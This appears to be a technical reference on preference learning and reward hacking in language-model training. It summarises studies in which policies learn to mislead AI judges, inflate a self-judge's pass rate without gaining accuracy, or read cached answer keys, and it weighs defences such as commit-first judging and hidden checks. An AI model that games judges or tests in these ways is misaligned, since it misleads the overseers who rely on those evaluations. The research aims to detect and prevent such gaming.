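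Some practical procedures limit the coverage coefficient by design. If a procedure draws n responses from the reference policy and selects one by any rule, no response becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the coefficient is at most n. Suppose a Best-of-Nash policy and its challengers each select from 64 samples. Against these challengers, the policy's true gap is at most its gap under the judge plus 128ε. To keep 128ε below 0.2, ε must be below about 0.0016.

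Confirming that an error is this small takes a lot of data. Suppose an evaluator knew the true preference probability for each of 10,000 test pairs, and the judge matched it exactly every time. The evaluator could be 95% confident only that the judge errs on fewer than about 3 pairs in 10,000. Each error could be as large as 1, so ε could still be about 0.017, which would raise the bound for "always A" from 0.02 to 0.36. Confirming that ε is below 0.0016 this way would take more than a million test pairs without a single error.

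Annotators give verdicts, not probabilities, which adds noise. The squared difference between the judge's probability and a single verdict is large on close comparisons even if the judge is perfect. An evaluator can remove this effect by asking two randomly chosen people about each pair, subtracting each verdict from the judge's probability, and multiplying the two differences. The average of these products estimates ε². But if most comparisons are close, the evaluator needs about six million pairs to measure ε² to within 0.0001, which is its value when ε is 0.01.

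Restricting the challengers also leaves open whether an uncovered response would truly beat the policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* bounds the true gap for a training method that keeps its policy from making any response much more likely than the reference policy does. The bound has two parts. One is the extra win rate that a challenger could gain by using poorly covered responses. The other is proportional to the coverage limit and shrinks with more data. The true gap can therefore be small if every policy has a nearly best response that the reference policy covers well, even if it covers other responses poorly. The medicine example meets this condition because A is the true best response to every policy and has a reference probability of 10%. The bound also assumes that the preference model can represent the true preference.

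It is hard to find out whether a real task meets such a condition, since the true best responses depend on P*. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls a related problem circular. A common condition in the theory of learning games from fixed data requires the data to cover every one-player departure from the equilibrium, which the learner is still trying to find. In a preference game, developers who already knew the Nash policy under P* would have little need for the guarantee.

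The reference policy may also cover a trained language model's responses poorly. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* cites an RLHF run in which the average ratio between a response's new and old probabilities exceeded e^25, or about 70 billion. It also reports an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models, one of which might supply the data for training the other. A coverage coefficient is at least e raised to the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy. If 456.4 is the divergence in that direction, the average coefficient is at least 10^198. Even a divergence of 10 implies a coefficient of at least 22,000.

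The paper defines coverage less strictly, by considering only errors that the preference model could make. Its coefficient is the largest ratio, across all candidate preference functions, of the squared error on contests between the Nash policy and any challenger to the squared error on the data. If the candidate functions are simple enough that accuracy on ordinary answers guarantees accuracy on unusual ones, the coefficient can stay moderate even where raw probabilities differ enormously. Nevertheless, the paper concludes that it "probably explodes in realistic scenarios".

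### Letting training query the true preference

For that reason, the same paper considers a setting in which the algorithm may query P* during training. In each round, the algorithm fits a preference model to all the comparisons collected so far and computes the Nash policy of the penalised game under that model. It also looks for an opponent whose comparisons with this policy are the ones the fitted model is most uncertain about. The two policies answer a batch of prompts, and the algorithm queries P* on each pair of answers and adds the results to the data for the next round. The data therefore come to include responses that the reference policy rarely gives. In the medicine example, once the policy or its opponent began to give H, comparisons under P* would expose the judge's error.

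The paper proves that, with high probability, the policy from at least one round is within a chosen distance of the equilibrium value under the true preference, P*. The guarantee applies to P* because the algorithm has access to it. The number of rounds depends on how often the preference model can mispredict new comparisons, and the number of verdicts per round depends on the number of candidate preference functions. With ten rounds, a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, getting within 0.1 takes about 360,000 verdicts per round, and a neural network corresponds to far more than a million candidates.

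The theorem again assumes that the true preference is one of the candidates. It also requires an exact Nash policy for each fitted model and an exact search for the most uncertain opponent. The practical version replaces the first with approximate self-play and the second with picking the best of four sampled responses. The guarantee is for the penalised game, so the true gap without the penalty could still be large.

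In the experiments, a preference model based on LLaMA-3-8B and trained on about 700,000 comparisons stood in for P*, because human verdicts would have cost too much. After three rounds, the trained policy beat a version trained on fixed data in 78% of comparisons judged by that same model. This result supports the claim that fresh verdicts help a policy satisfy whatever judge supplies them. If developers hired annotators as the judge, the guarantee would apply to the annotators' verdicts, including mistakes they made because they were hurrying.

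## Does comparing pairs of responses, instead of scoring each one, prevent hacking?

A judge that compares pairs avoids one kind of error that scores introduce, but training can still exploit the judge's other errors, especially on responses unlike those in the judge's training data. Munos and colleagues write that optimising preferences directly has "the potential to avoid reward hacking". They do not test this, but they make two relevant arguments, that a pairwise judge depends less on which responses its training data contained and that a Nash policy can mix responses where a policy trained on scores would settle on one.

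### How training data can distort scores

In the XYZ cycle, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 2/3. No scores fit all three comparisons, so the best-fitting scores favour the most common pairs in the data. If Z is very rare, nearly all the useful comparisons are between X and Y, and X scores about 0.69 higher than Y.

Now suppose that X is very rare, while Y and Z are equally common. Y scores about 0.69 higher than Z. X beats Y and loses to Z by the same margin, so its score falls halfway between theirs. Y now ranks above X, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives Y a 59% chance of beating X, although people still prefer X two times in three. A policy that moved from X to Y because of these scores would have hacked the judge by the pairwise definition.

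With enough data, a pairwise judge would return 2/3 for X against Y in both cases, so it avoids this error. Munos and colleagues are right to count that as an advantage.

Their argument assumes that data is unlimited, that the model is flexible enough, and that both responses in a pair occur in the data. For real models, they state only a "general expectation" that a pairwise judge will depend less on the policy that generated its data.

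The condition about which pairs occur matters most for hacking. Suppose annotators compared X with Z and Y with Z, but never X with Y. A score model infers the missing verdict from the other two, and the inference is sound if the preferences really come from scores. A pairwise judge can represent cycles because its verdicts don't have to be consistent in this way, but this also means the data doesn't determine its verdict on X and Y, which depends on how the neural network generalises. Pairs are also harder to cover than single responses, since data with 90% of the responses that a policy might give can contain at most 81% of the pairs.

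Munos and colleagues also argue that developers who alternate between training and collecting new comparisons have to relearn a reward model in each round, because the responses have changed, but can keep a pairwise judge and add the new comparisons to its data. This could help against hacking if the new comparisons include the responses that the policy has started using to exploit the judge.

### When mixing limits the damage

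When preferences cycle, mixing responses protects against small errors by the judge. Suppose the judge gives Z a 72% chance of beating X, when the true chance is 67%, and is right about the other two pairs. The Nash policy under this judge answers Y about 40% of the time and X and Z about 30% each, and its gap under the true preference is only about 0.03. If all three responses are equally common in the data, scores fitted to the same judge's preferences rank Z first. A policy that maximises the score always answers Z, and its true gap is 1/3.

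Comparing pairs does not prevent hacking if the judge wrongly prefers one response to all the others. In the medicine example, the invented citations lead the judge to prefer H to A, and H to B, more than half the time, so the Nash policy under the judge always gives H.

The experiments by Munos and colleagues do not show which approach is more resistant to hacking. With PaLM 2 Large as the judge, their best Nash policy beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of summary comparisons, and both policies beat the starting model at least 98% of the time. They did not check whether either policy had exploited the learned model that judged it during training. They also caution that the two approaches used different learned models, which may have differed in quality, and say they did not aim to show that either method was superior.

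### Training runs with pairwise rewards

Some later studies do report less hacking with pairwise rewards. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models at Alibaba to write creatively, mostly in Chinese. Their pairwise judge is a language model that writes a critique of two responses and then scores both. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the training algorithm picks one at random as the reference. Every response the judge scores above the reference earns +1, and the rest earn −1. The comparison run started from the same base model but used a different training algorithm and a conventional reward model, which scores one response at a time.

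The model trained on scores wrote responses that were 45% longer on average and contained about seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request, which Jia and colleagues consider a typical hack in creative writing. Some of its responses became unreadable early in training. On the team's own test set, the pairwise model scored 3.84 and the model trained on scores 2.83. On WritingBench, a public benchmark, the pairwise model scored lower, 8.29 to 8.87, and Jia and colleagues attribute the other model's higher score to hacking. Their own test relies on another reward model that scores single responses, although they report that its scores agree closely with human ratings.

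Raters also compared two models that had started from a fine-tuned model instead of the base model. Of 166 pairs, they preferred the pairwise model's response in 28 and the other model's in 18, and called the remaining 120 equal. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the pairwise model is better.

Besides comparing pairs, the pairwise judge wrote critiques, learned from a smaller and more selective dataset, and was used with its own training algorithm. Any of these differences could have reduced the hacking. The judge was also less accurate than the reward model on held-out human preferences about creative writing (57.5% versus 64.7%). If the policy trained with it really was less hacked, accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to how well a judge would resist hacking during training.

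Other reports have similar limitations. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses repeated phrases as a sign of hacking. Its trained model had a repetition score of 7.52, compared with 11.51 for the starting model and 13.58 for a model trained on a more conventional reward. But the method combined pairwise rewards with a training curriculum, so the comparison does not separate their effects. *UniCreative* (2026) cites resistance to hacks such as excessive length as a reason for choosing a pairwise judge. This explains the design but does not test whether the judge resists those hacks.

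*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) rewards a policy with its probability of beating a reference answer and claims that this reduces the risk of hacking. One plausible reason is that a win probability cannot exceed 1. If a response already leads the reference by 5 points, raising the lead to 10 adds 5 points to a score but only about 0.007 to the win probability, so further exaggerating a feature that the judge favors soon adds almost nothing to the reward. The framework applies the same formula to the difference between two scores, so developers can limit the reward this way without a pairwise judge. The limit also doesn't prevent the policy from learning to give a response like H, which the judge prefers without any exaggeration.

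The closest thing to a controlled comparison gives a less favourable result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the true preference. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, trained policies against those judges, and had the large model evaluate the results. Most of their judges scored single responses, but they also tested pairwise judges in the same way. With a pairwise judge, a response's reward was the share of the policy's other responses to the same prompt that it beat.

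The pairwise judge that did not reason before giving its verdict agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of held-out comparisons. The policy trained against it still showed severe reward hacking, as did the policies trained against the corresponding judges that scored single responses.

Liu and colleagues trained a policy against a pairwise judge that reasoned before its verdict, and the policy learned to write text that misleads AI judges. The judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b 94.8% of the time, and the policy also did well when gpt-oss-120b judged it. Some of the policy's text exploited the comparison by misrepresenting what the user had asked for, so that the competing answer seemed to fall short. This tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. The policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored about as well on that benchmark as OpenAI's much stronger o3. Training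 with pairwise judges took roughly six times as long, so the team ran only this small set of experiments.

Training a reward model on pairwise comparisons doesn't prevent hacking either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write stories, using a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. The reward kept rising, but the policy's score on an outside benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), which examines how to train reward models, reports that even the general benefits of pairwise training objectives are inconsistent. Pairwise objectives helped in studies of mathematical reasoning and speech quality, but not reliably in Atari games.

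### Why a pairwise judge errs outside its data

Preference hacking, as Gupta and colleagues call it, is possible because many preference functions fit the recorded verdicts almost equally well but disagree about pairs outside the data. Developers use the function that fits best, and training can then steer the model toward responses that this function overrates.

A natural remedy is pessimism, which means training the policy against the worst preference function that still fits the data. The policy π then maximises

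min over μ of min over P of P(π ≻ μ)

where μ ranges over all challengers and P over all the preference functions that fit the data. Gupta and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong.

In the example, y₁ always beats y₂, and y₃ never appears in the data. A sensible policy would always give y₁. But a challenger that gives y₃ could beat that policy every time under some preference function that fits the data, so the policy's guaranteed win rate is zero. Always giving y₃ has the same weakness, because y₁ might always beat it.

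Let π₁ and π₃ be the probabilities that the policy gives y₁ and y₃. If the challenger gives y₁ and y₁ beats everything else, the policy can win only when it also gives y₁, and then it wins half the time, so its win rate is π₁/2. Likewise, if the challenger gives y₃ and y₃ beats everything else, the win rate is π₃/2. The guaranteed win rate therefore cannot exceed the smaller of π₁/2 and π₃/2. Since π₁ and π₃ add up to at most 1, the best choice is to set both to 1/2, which guarantees a win rate of 1/4.

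The pessimistic policy therefore gives a response that nobody has evaluated half the time. Suppose y₁ truly beats y₃ with probability γ. A policy that always gives y₁ then beats the pessimistic one with probability 1/4 + γ/2, or 75% of the time if y₃ is as bad as possible. (Gupta and colleagues print 1/2 + γ/2, which would be right only if comparisons in which both policies give y₁ counted as wins instead of ties.)

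Pessimism works better with scores than with pairs, because the worst case for an unfamiliar response is a low score, so the policy avoids it. With pairs, an unfamiliar response may be bad when the policy gives it but excellent when the challenger does, so the policy has to hedge against both possibilities.

### Restricting the challenger

Gupta and colleagues' solution keeps the pessimism but restricts the challenger to responses that the data cover well. In the example, the challenger can then give only y₁ or y₂. Always giving y₁ guarantees a win rate of one half, so it becomes the best policy.

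For larger problems, they define coverage by how much the preference functions that fit the data disagree with each other. A set of policies is covered, with constant C, if the mean squared disagreement between any two of these functions on contests between policies in the set is at most C times their mean squared disagreement on the data. This holds, for example, if no policy in the set makes any response more than √C times as likely as it is in the data.

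Let ε be an upper bound on the average absolute disagreement between any two of the functions on pairs from the data. If the true preference P* is one of them, the restricted pessimistic policy π satisfies

P*(π ≻ μ) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε)

for every covered challenger μ. The proof leaves out the KL penalty. It starts from a policy that no covered challenger beats under P* and limits how much worse that policy could look under any other function that fits the data. The pessimistic policy's worst case is at least as good, because that is what it maximises.

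The guarantee is weak unless the disagreement ε is small. With C = 4, the challengers can make a response at most twice as likely as it is in the data. If ε is 0.01, the guaranteed win rate is only 10%, and raising it to 45% requires an ε of about 0.00016. The factor of 2 in the formula is unnecessary, because the squared difference between two probabilities is never larger than the difference itself. Removing it gives 1/2 − √(Cε), or 30% when ε is 0.01. Even this tighter bound does not cover challengers whose responses are rare or missing in the data. The guarantee also concerns P*, which here stands for the preferences of the people who labelled the data.

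The practical algorithm, P3O, trains the policy to win more often while training the judge to lower the policy's win rate. A penalty keeps the judge close to its original verdicts on ordinary responses. In the medicine example, the judge could lower H's win rate with almost no penalty, since H hardly ever occurs in ordinary responses, but reversing the well-supported verdict that A beats B would incur a large penalty. H would therefore lose its advantage, while A would keep its advantage over B. A variant called PRPO does the same with a reward model in place of the pairwise judge.

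Gupta and colleagues tested the restriction on the challenger in simulated games with three responses, one of them rare in the data. The restriction worked well when the rare response was truly worse than the others. When the rare response was truly better, an ordinary Nash policy without the restriction could do better if the data contained even a few comparisons with that response.

The language-model experiments left out the part of P3O that pulls the challenger towards the data, on the grounds that the starting model already resembled the data. The challenger was a running average of past policies, so unlike the challenger in the theory, it never searched for unfamiliar responses. These experiments therefore mainly test the pessimism.

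### Pessimism matters more than pairs

The experiments compared five methods:

| Method | What it learns from | Pessimistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | The recorded comparisons, with no separate judge | No |
| REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | A reward model | No |
| Nash-EMA, from Munos and colleagues | A pairwise judge | No |
| PRPO | A reward model | Yes |
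| P3O | A pairwise judge | Yes |

One task was to summarise Reddit posts, with a 770-million-parameter policy and 3-billion-parameter judges. The other was to continue conversations as a helpful assistant, with 8-billion-parameter policies and judges. Gemini 1.5 Flash evaluated the results by comparing each pair of responses in both orders. Gupta and colleagues also used its judgments to choose each method's settings and best saved version. This gave the older methods a fair chance to avoid hacking, but it also meant that the evaluation was not independent of the tuning.

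The table shows how often the first method beat the second, using each method's best version. For the assistant task, Gemini judged the same models twice, once with plain instructions that asked which response was more helpful and once with instructions that asked for a response that was helpful but not overly verbose.

| Contest | What differs | Summaries | Assistant, plain instructions | Assistant, concise instructions |
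|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-EMA against REINFORCE | Pairs or scores, without pessimism | 51% | 71% | 55% |
| P3O against PRPO | Pairs or scores, with pessimism | 53% | 59% | 51% |
| PRPO against REINFORCE | Pessimism, with scores | 58% | 46% | 59% |
| P3O against Nash-EMA | Pessimism, with pairs | 66% | 33% | 59% |

On summaries, comparing pairs instead of scoring each response made little difference, while pessimism helped with both approaches. The assistant results under the concise instructions show a similar pattern. Gupta and colleagues interpret P3O's lead over PRPO as an advantage of general preference models, but that lead is small except under the plain instructions. The methods in each comparison also differ in other details, so the table does not perfectly isolate the effect of each factor.

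The style of the responses suggests that Nash-EMA's pairwise judge did not prevent hacking. In the assistant task, responses from Nash-EMA and REINFORCE were roughly 40–50% longer than those from the pessimistic methods, and nearly all of REINFORCE's responses and more than half of Nash-EMA's were formatted as lists. Gupta and colleagues treat these features as common hacks. Summaries from Nash-EMA, REINFORCE and DPO were also longer than those in the data, while summaries from the pessimistic methods settled at about the average length of the ones annotators had preferred.

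When the penalty for leaving the reference policy was weak, REINFORCE's summaries won almost every comparison with the starting model under the training judge, but their win rate under Gemini steadily fell. Stronger penalties prevented the fall but limited the improvement. How far the pessimistic policies moved from the reference policy is less clear. For summaries, they moved further than REINFORCE according to the paper's text, which the earlier account of these experiments follows, but a figure caption describes their divergence as lower.

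### The evaluator is a proxy too

The results for Nash-EMA depend heavily on the instructions given to Gemini. Nash-EMA beat P3O 67% of the time under the plain instructions but only 41% of the time under the concise ones, although neither model had changed. If the concise instructions came closer to the true preference, the plain ones would overrate Nash-EMA by a D of 0.26, and moving from P3O to Nash-EMA would count as hacking the judge. But if users wanted long, thorough answers, the verdict under the plain instructions might be right. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Gemini, under the plain instructions, happened to share the training judge's preference for long responses with many lists. They did not ask people to compare the models.

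The summary results have the opposite problem. Gemini was instructed to prefer "very short and high quality summaries", which favours the pessimistic methods because their summaries were shorter. In one example from the paper, a woman who had a baby a year earlier asks why her pelvis and knees hurt when she runs. Nash-EMA's longer summary mentions the baby, but P3O's leaves it out, though a doctor or physiotherapist would want to know about it.

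## Has training been seen to satisfy the judge while true quality stood still?

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Chenyu Zhou (not the Zhou of the EGPO paper) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. As judge, the model accepted 72% of its answers before training and 94% afterwards. Only 20% were correct after training, about the same share as before.

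### How the model learned to pass

Zhou trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then judged them without seeing the published solutions. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. A separate program checked whether each final answer on a test set exactly matched the published one. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to this check.

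Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning mode and asking for only a final answer and a brief trace of the working. The same model got 93% right when it solved the problems independently as a verifier, so the 20% reflects these restrictions, which left many wrong answers for training to exploit.

One model both wrote and judged the answers, so training could have made the judge more lenient without making the answers more convincing. Zhou tested this with a frozen copy of the original judge. On a 128-question subset, the frozen judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers the model wrote before training and 89% of those it wrote afterwards. The wrong answers it accepted from the trained model were shorter on average and clearly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

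A control run used the same algorithm (DPO) and data but rewarded exact matches with the published solution. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the difference between the pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. When the reward came from the judge instead, the pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. This is good evidence that the judge's reward, rather than DPO itself, inflated the pass rate.

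### The same figures as duality gaps

Zhou did not compute a duality gap, and the judge scored single answers instead of comparing pairs. To convert the figures, suppose that an accepted answer always beats a rejected one and that two answers with the same verdict tie. If a policy passes on a share p of questions, a challenger that always gives an acceptable answer wins on the remaining 1 − p and ties on the rest. Its win rate is (1 − p) + p/2, so

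gap under the judge = 2 × (1 − p/2) − 1 = 1 − p

The same steps, with correctness in place of acceptance, give a true gap of one minus accuracy. The conversion assumes that every question has a correct answer and an answer the judge would accept. The gaps in this table are this reference's own calculations from Zhou's results on the full test set of 1,319 questions. The figures after training are averages over three runs.

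| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| Accuracy | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| Gap under the judge | 0.284 | 0.062 |
| Gap under the true preference | 0.791 | 0.798 |
| True gap minus gap under the judge | 0.507 | 0.736 |

The last row is the pass rate minus accuracy, which Zhou calls the judge–truth gap. (Zhou reports 0.735 after training, and the table differs only because of rounding.) A developer who tracked the gap under the judge would have seen it fall by 78%, while the true gap did not change.

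By the same rule, the trained model's win rate against the original is one half plus half the change in pass rate or accuracy. The trained model wins 61% of comparisons under the judge, but its true win rate is 49.7%, so the judge's error D is about 0.11. Taken literally, these numbers meet the pairwise definition of hacking, but the drop in accuracy is small enough to be sampling error. It is safer to say that training satisfied the judge without improving accuracy.

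A challenger that always answered correctly would beat the trained model in true quality 90% of the time. The judge accepts about 96% of the model's correct answers and 94% of its answers overall, so it would probably give that challenger a win rate barely above one half. This is the kind of underrated challenger that matters in the earlier inequality between the two gaps.

### Where the judge's score rose less, or not at all

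Zhou proves that the judge–truth gap cannot exceed one minus accuracy. This only restates that the duality gap under the judge cannot be negative. The bound limits how large the inflation can be, and the experiments measure how close training came to that limit.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible judge–truth gap | Observed judge–truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
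| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B model, chain of thought | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

There was little inflation when the model used chain of thought, reasoning at length before answering. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but the model gave few wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were true, and Zhou found no hacking, although the bound would have allowed some.

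The results also varied between runs with identical settings. Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 with no significant change in accuracy, and in the other two it did not rise. By the conversion above, the gap under the judge fell from about 0.35 to between 0.14 and 0.19 in the three hacked runs, while the true gap stayed near 0.76.

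The hacked Gemma answers became longer, but the wrong answers that fooled the Qwen judge became shorter. A developer watching only for growing length, a common sign of hacking, would have missed the Qwen case.

### Checks the policy cannot train against

The exact-match check exposed the hack immediately. On 128 questions, an accuracy of 0.20 has a margin of error of about 0.07, which is far smaller than the gap between that accuracy and the pass rate of 0.94. Developers can therefore detect a failure this large with a few dozen trusted answers, although confirming a one-point drop in accuracy would take thousands.

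An outside check must also include cases where the exploit fails. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write short programs and repeatedly kept the two highest-scoring programs from each batch. Half of a program's score came from a set of visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. The experiment trained neither model, so only selection could exploit the judge's errors.

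One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests. The winning program also merged the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, which do not touch. The judge cited the line responsible as a reason for a perfect score. The visible test of touching intervals missed the error because it used a pair that shared an endpoint, which the correct program and the faulty one both merge. The hidden tests used random intervals, and the first case exposed the error.

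Gozel usefully proposes that, for each hidden check, some known wrong program should pass every visible test and fail the hidden check. Twelve of the thirteen hidden checks met this criterion. Two of the thirteen tested for something the task description did not specify, but removing them did not change which programs counted as hacked.

The policy also must not have access to the answers to an outside check. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes agents that found cached answer keys in their working environment and scored 100% when their true capability was 68%. In another case, an automatic optimiser deleted correct compliance rules to match a corrupted label. Wahi recommends allowing the judge to reject a change that passes mechanical checks, but not to approve one that fails them.

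### Human comparisons with strong challengers

Most chatbot answers have no answer key, so the closest substitute is the expert comparison with strong challengers described earlier. If the judge chose the challengers in Zhou's experiment, many would also be convincing wrong answers, and reviewers would often have to declare a tie between two wrong answers. A challenger written by someone who had worked through the problem would win about nine times in ten.

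People can also notice a pattern that a strong judge misses. Liu and colleagues, whose pairwise results appeared in the previous section, also trained a policy against a reasoning judge that scored single answers. A stronger judge, which they used to measure true quality, gave the policy high scores. When the team read 100 of the answers, they found the same deceptive strategy throughout. The stronger judge still failed to detect this strategy after they rewrote its instructions to target it.

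Human reviewers can also be fooled, but researchers dispute how readily training teaches a model to fool them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argued that standard RLHF can make models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the evidence. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. They also noted that the reward in the programming task came from only the two easiest tests for each problem. The critique weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but it does not show that reviewers can reliably spot wrong answers optimised to look right.

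*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that having two AI systems argue against each other in front of the judge during training can reduce reward hacking, presumably because each has a reason to point out the other's errors.

### Why a panel of judges helps less

An option that takes fewer resources is to ask several AI judges and accept an answer only if all of them do. Zhou gave the 4B model's answers to judges that came from other model families and had played no part in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each accepted in the run where the three-family panel did best.

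| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Strict panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

The strict panel still passed 55% of the wrong answers in this run, and 65% on average over three runs. Qwen and Gemma caught hardly any errors that Llama had missed. The panel also rejected more than a third of the correct answers.

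Zhou attributes the result to a blind spot that the judges share. The judges did tend to accept the same wrong answers, but if their errors had been independent, with the same acceptance rates, the panel would still have passed 47%. Most of the panel's failure comes from how easily each judge was fooled, and the overlap between their errors accounts for the remaining eight points. The overlap mattered more on programming problems before any training. Three judges unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, more than twice the rate that independent errors would produce.

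If every question has an answer that all three judges accept, the earlier conversion puts the model's gap under the panel at about 0.50 before training and 0.43 afterwards. These figures are less misleading than the 0.06 under the original judge, but the drop still wrongly suggests that the model improved.

Training against the panel left accuracy unchanged but raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. After training, a 14B judge that had no role in the reward accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

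Larger panels face the same difficulty. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and so were worth about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. On a pairwise preference benchmark, the nine were worth 2.0. When all nine agreed on one of the sentence questions, the majority of 100 human annotators agreed with them 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been almost certainly right.

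*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a weaker correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the more accurate frontier judges. The paper recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that judges share. Neither study trained a policy against the panel. Training would probably make the panel even less useful, because training favours the wrong answers that every judge accepts.

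### Making the judge answer first

The most effective defence in Zhou's experiments required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the model's, and to accept the model's answer only if the two matched. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the model's answer throughout. When Zhou had only told it to solve the problem itself before scoring the model's answer, it had accepted 71.9%. The lower rate represents about one acceptance among fewer than 100 wrong answers, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

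Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency of a judge to be drawn towards an answer it has been shown. If the judge worked independently, it would accept a wrong answer only when it made the same mistake itself, so its false acceptance rate would be at most its own error rate of about 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, about ten times as high, so Zhou concludes that the shown answer had influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution.

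In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer. On the full test set, it then accepted 97% of the correct answers and about 1% of the wrong ones. By the same conversion as before, the trained model's gap under this judge would be about 0.80, almost exactly its true gap. When Zhou used this judge's verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented the hack, but the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed flat.

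More room to reason may explain part of the improvement. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that scored a shown answer could write up to 256 tokens, while the verifier that solved the problem first had its reasoning mode on and could write up to 2,048. Zhou says the two conditions in the main comparison, which produced 71.9% and 1.2%, differed only in whether the judge committed to an answer first.

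The defence depends on a judge that can do the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having a judge pick its favourite of 16 programs for each problem. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first reduced the judge–truth gap for the chosen programs from 0.378 to 0.227. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first increased the gap from 0.588 to 0.637.

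Gozel found both outcomes with a single judge. On the interval task, committing first cut the number of hacked programs from 90 and 93 to zero in both runs. On another task, reading durations from text, the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own program wrongly accepted malformed durations. In one run, the search settled at exactly the judge's level of correctness, passing two thirds of the hidden checks but scoring 0.99 because it matched the judge's mistake.

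To predict this, Gozel asked each judge to solve each task three times. Opus never solved the duration task and solved the interval task once. Its success on the interval task may therefore be partly luck, since it committed to a single solution in each run, and the only recorded solution happened to be right. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task all three times. As an ordinary judge on that task, without committing to a solution first, it was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs. The study covered only four small tasks, and Gozel discloses that she is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

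She also audited the default judge settings of eight popular evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 relevant configurations made the judge commit before seeing the answer. Nine showed it the answer and told it to reason step by step, which is close to the instruction that failed in Zhou's test.

Committing first is hard to apply to open-ended answers, which preference games usually concern, because two good essays will not match. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a scoring guide or executable tests instead, but did not try this. Another option is to give the judge a reference answer from a stronger model or a person. *References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that this makes judges more accurate, especially weaker ones, and that policies trained with such judges score higher on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. AI judges score both benchmarks, so the higher scores could partly reflect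 errors that those judges share with the training judge.

### Which errors training finds first

A judge may have many errors that a given training run never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed that the first error a policy exploits is the one that earns the most undeserved rewards at the start. They estimate this as

exposure = N × p × f

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is how often the starting policy produces a particular kind of bad response, and f is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a bad response that appears 1% of the time and that the judge accepts 80% of the time earns about two rewards per step. One that appears 0.01% of the time earns at most about 0.03, even if the judge always accepts it.

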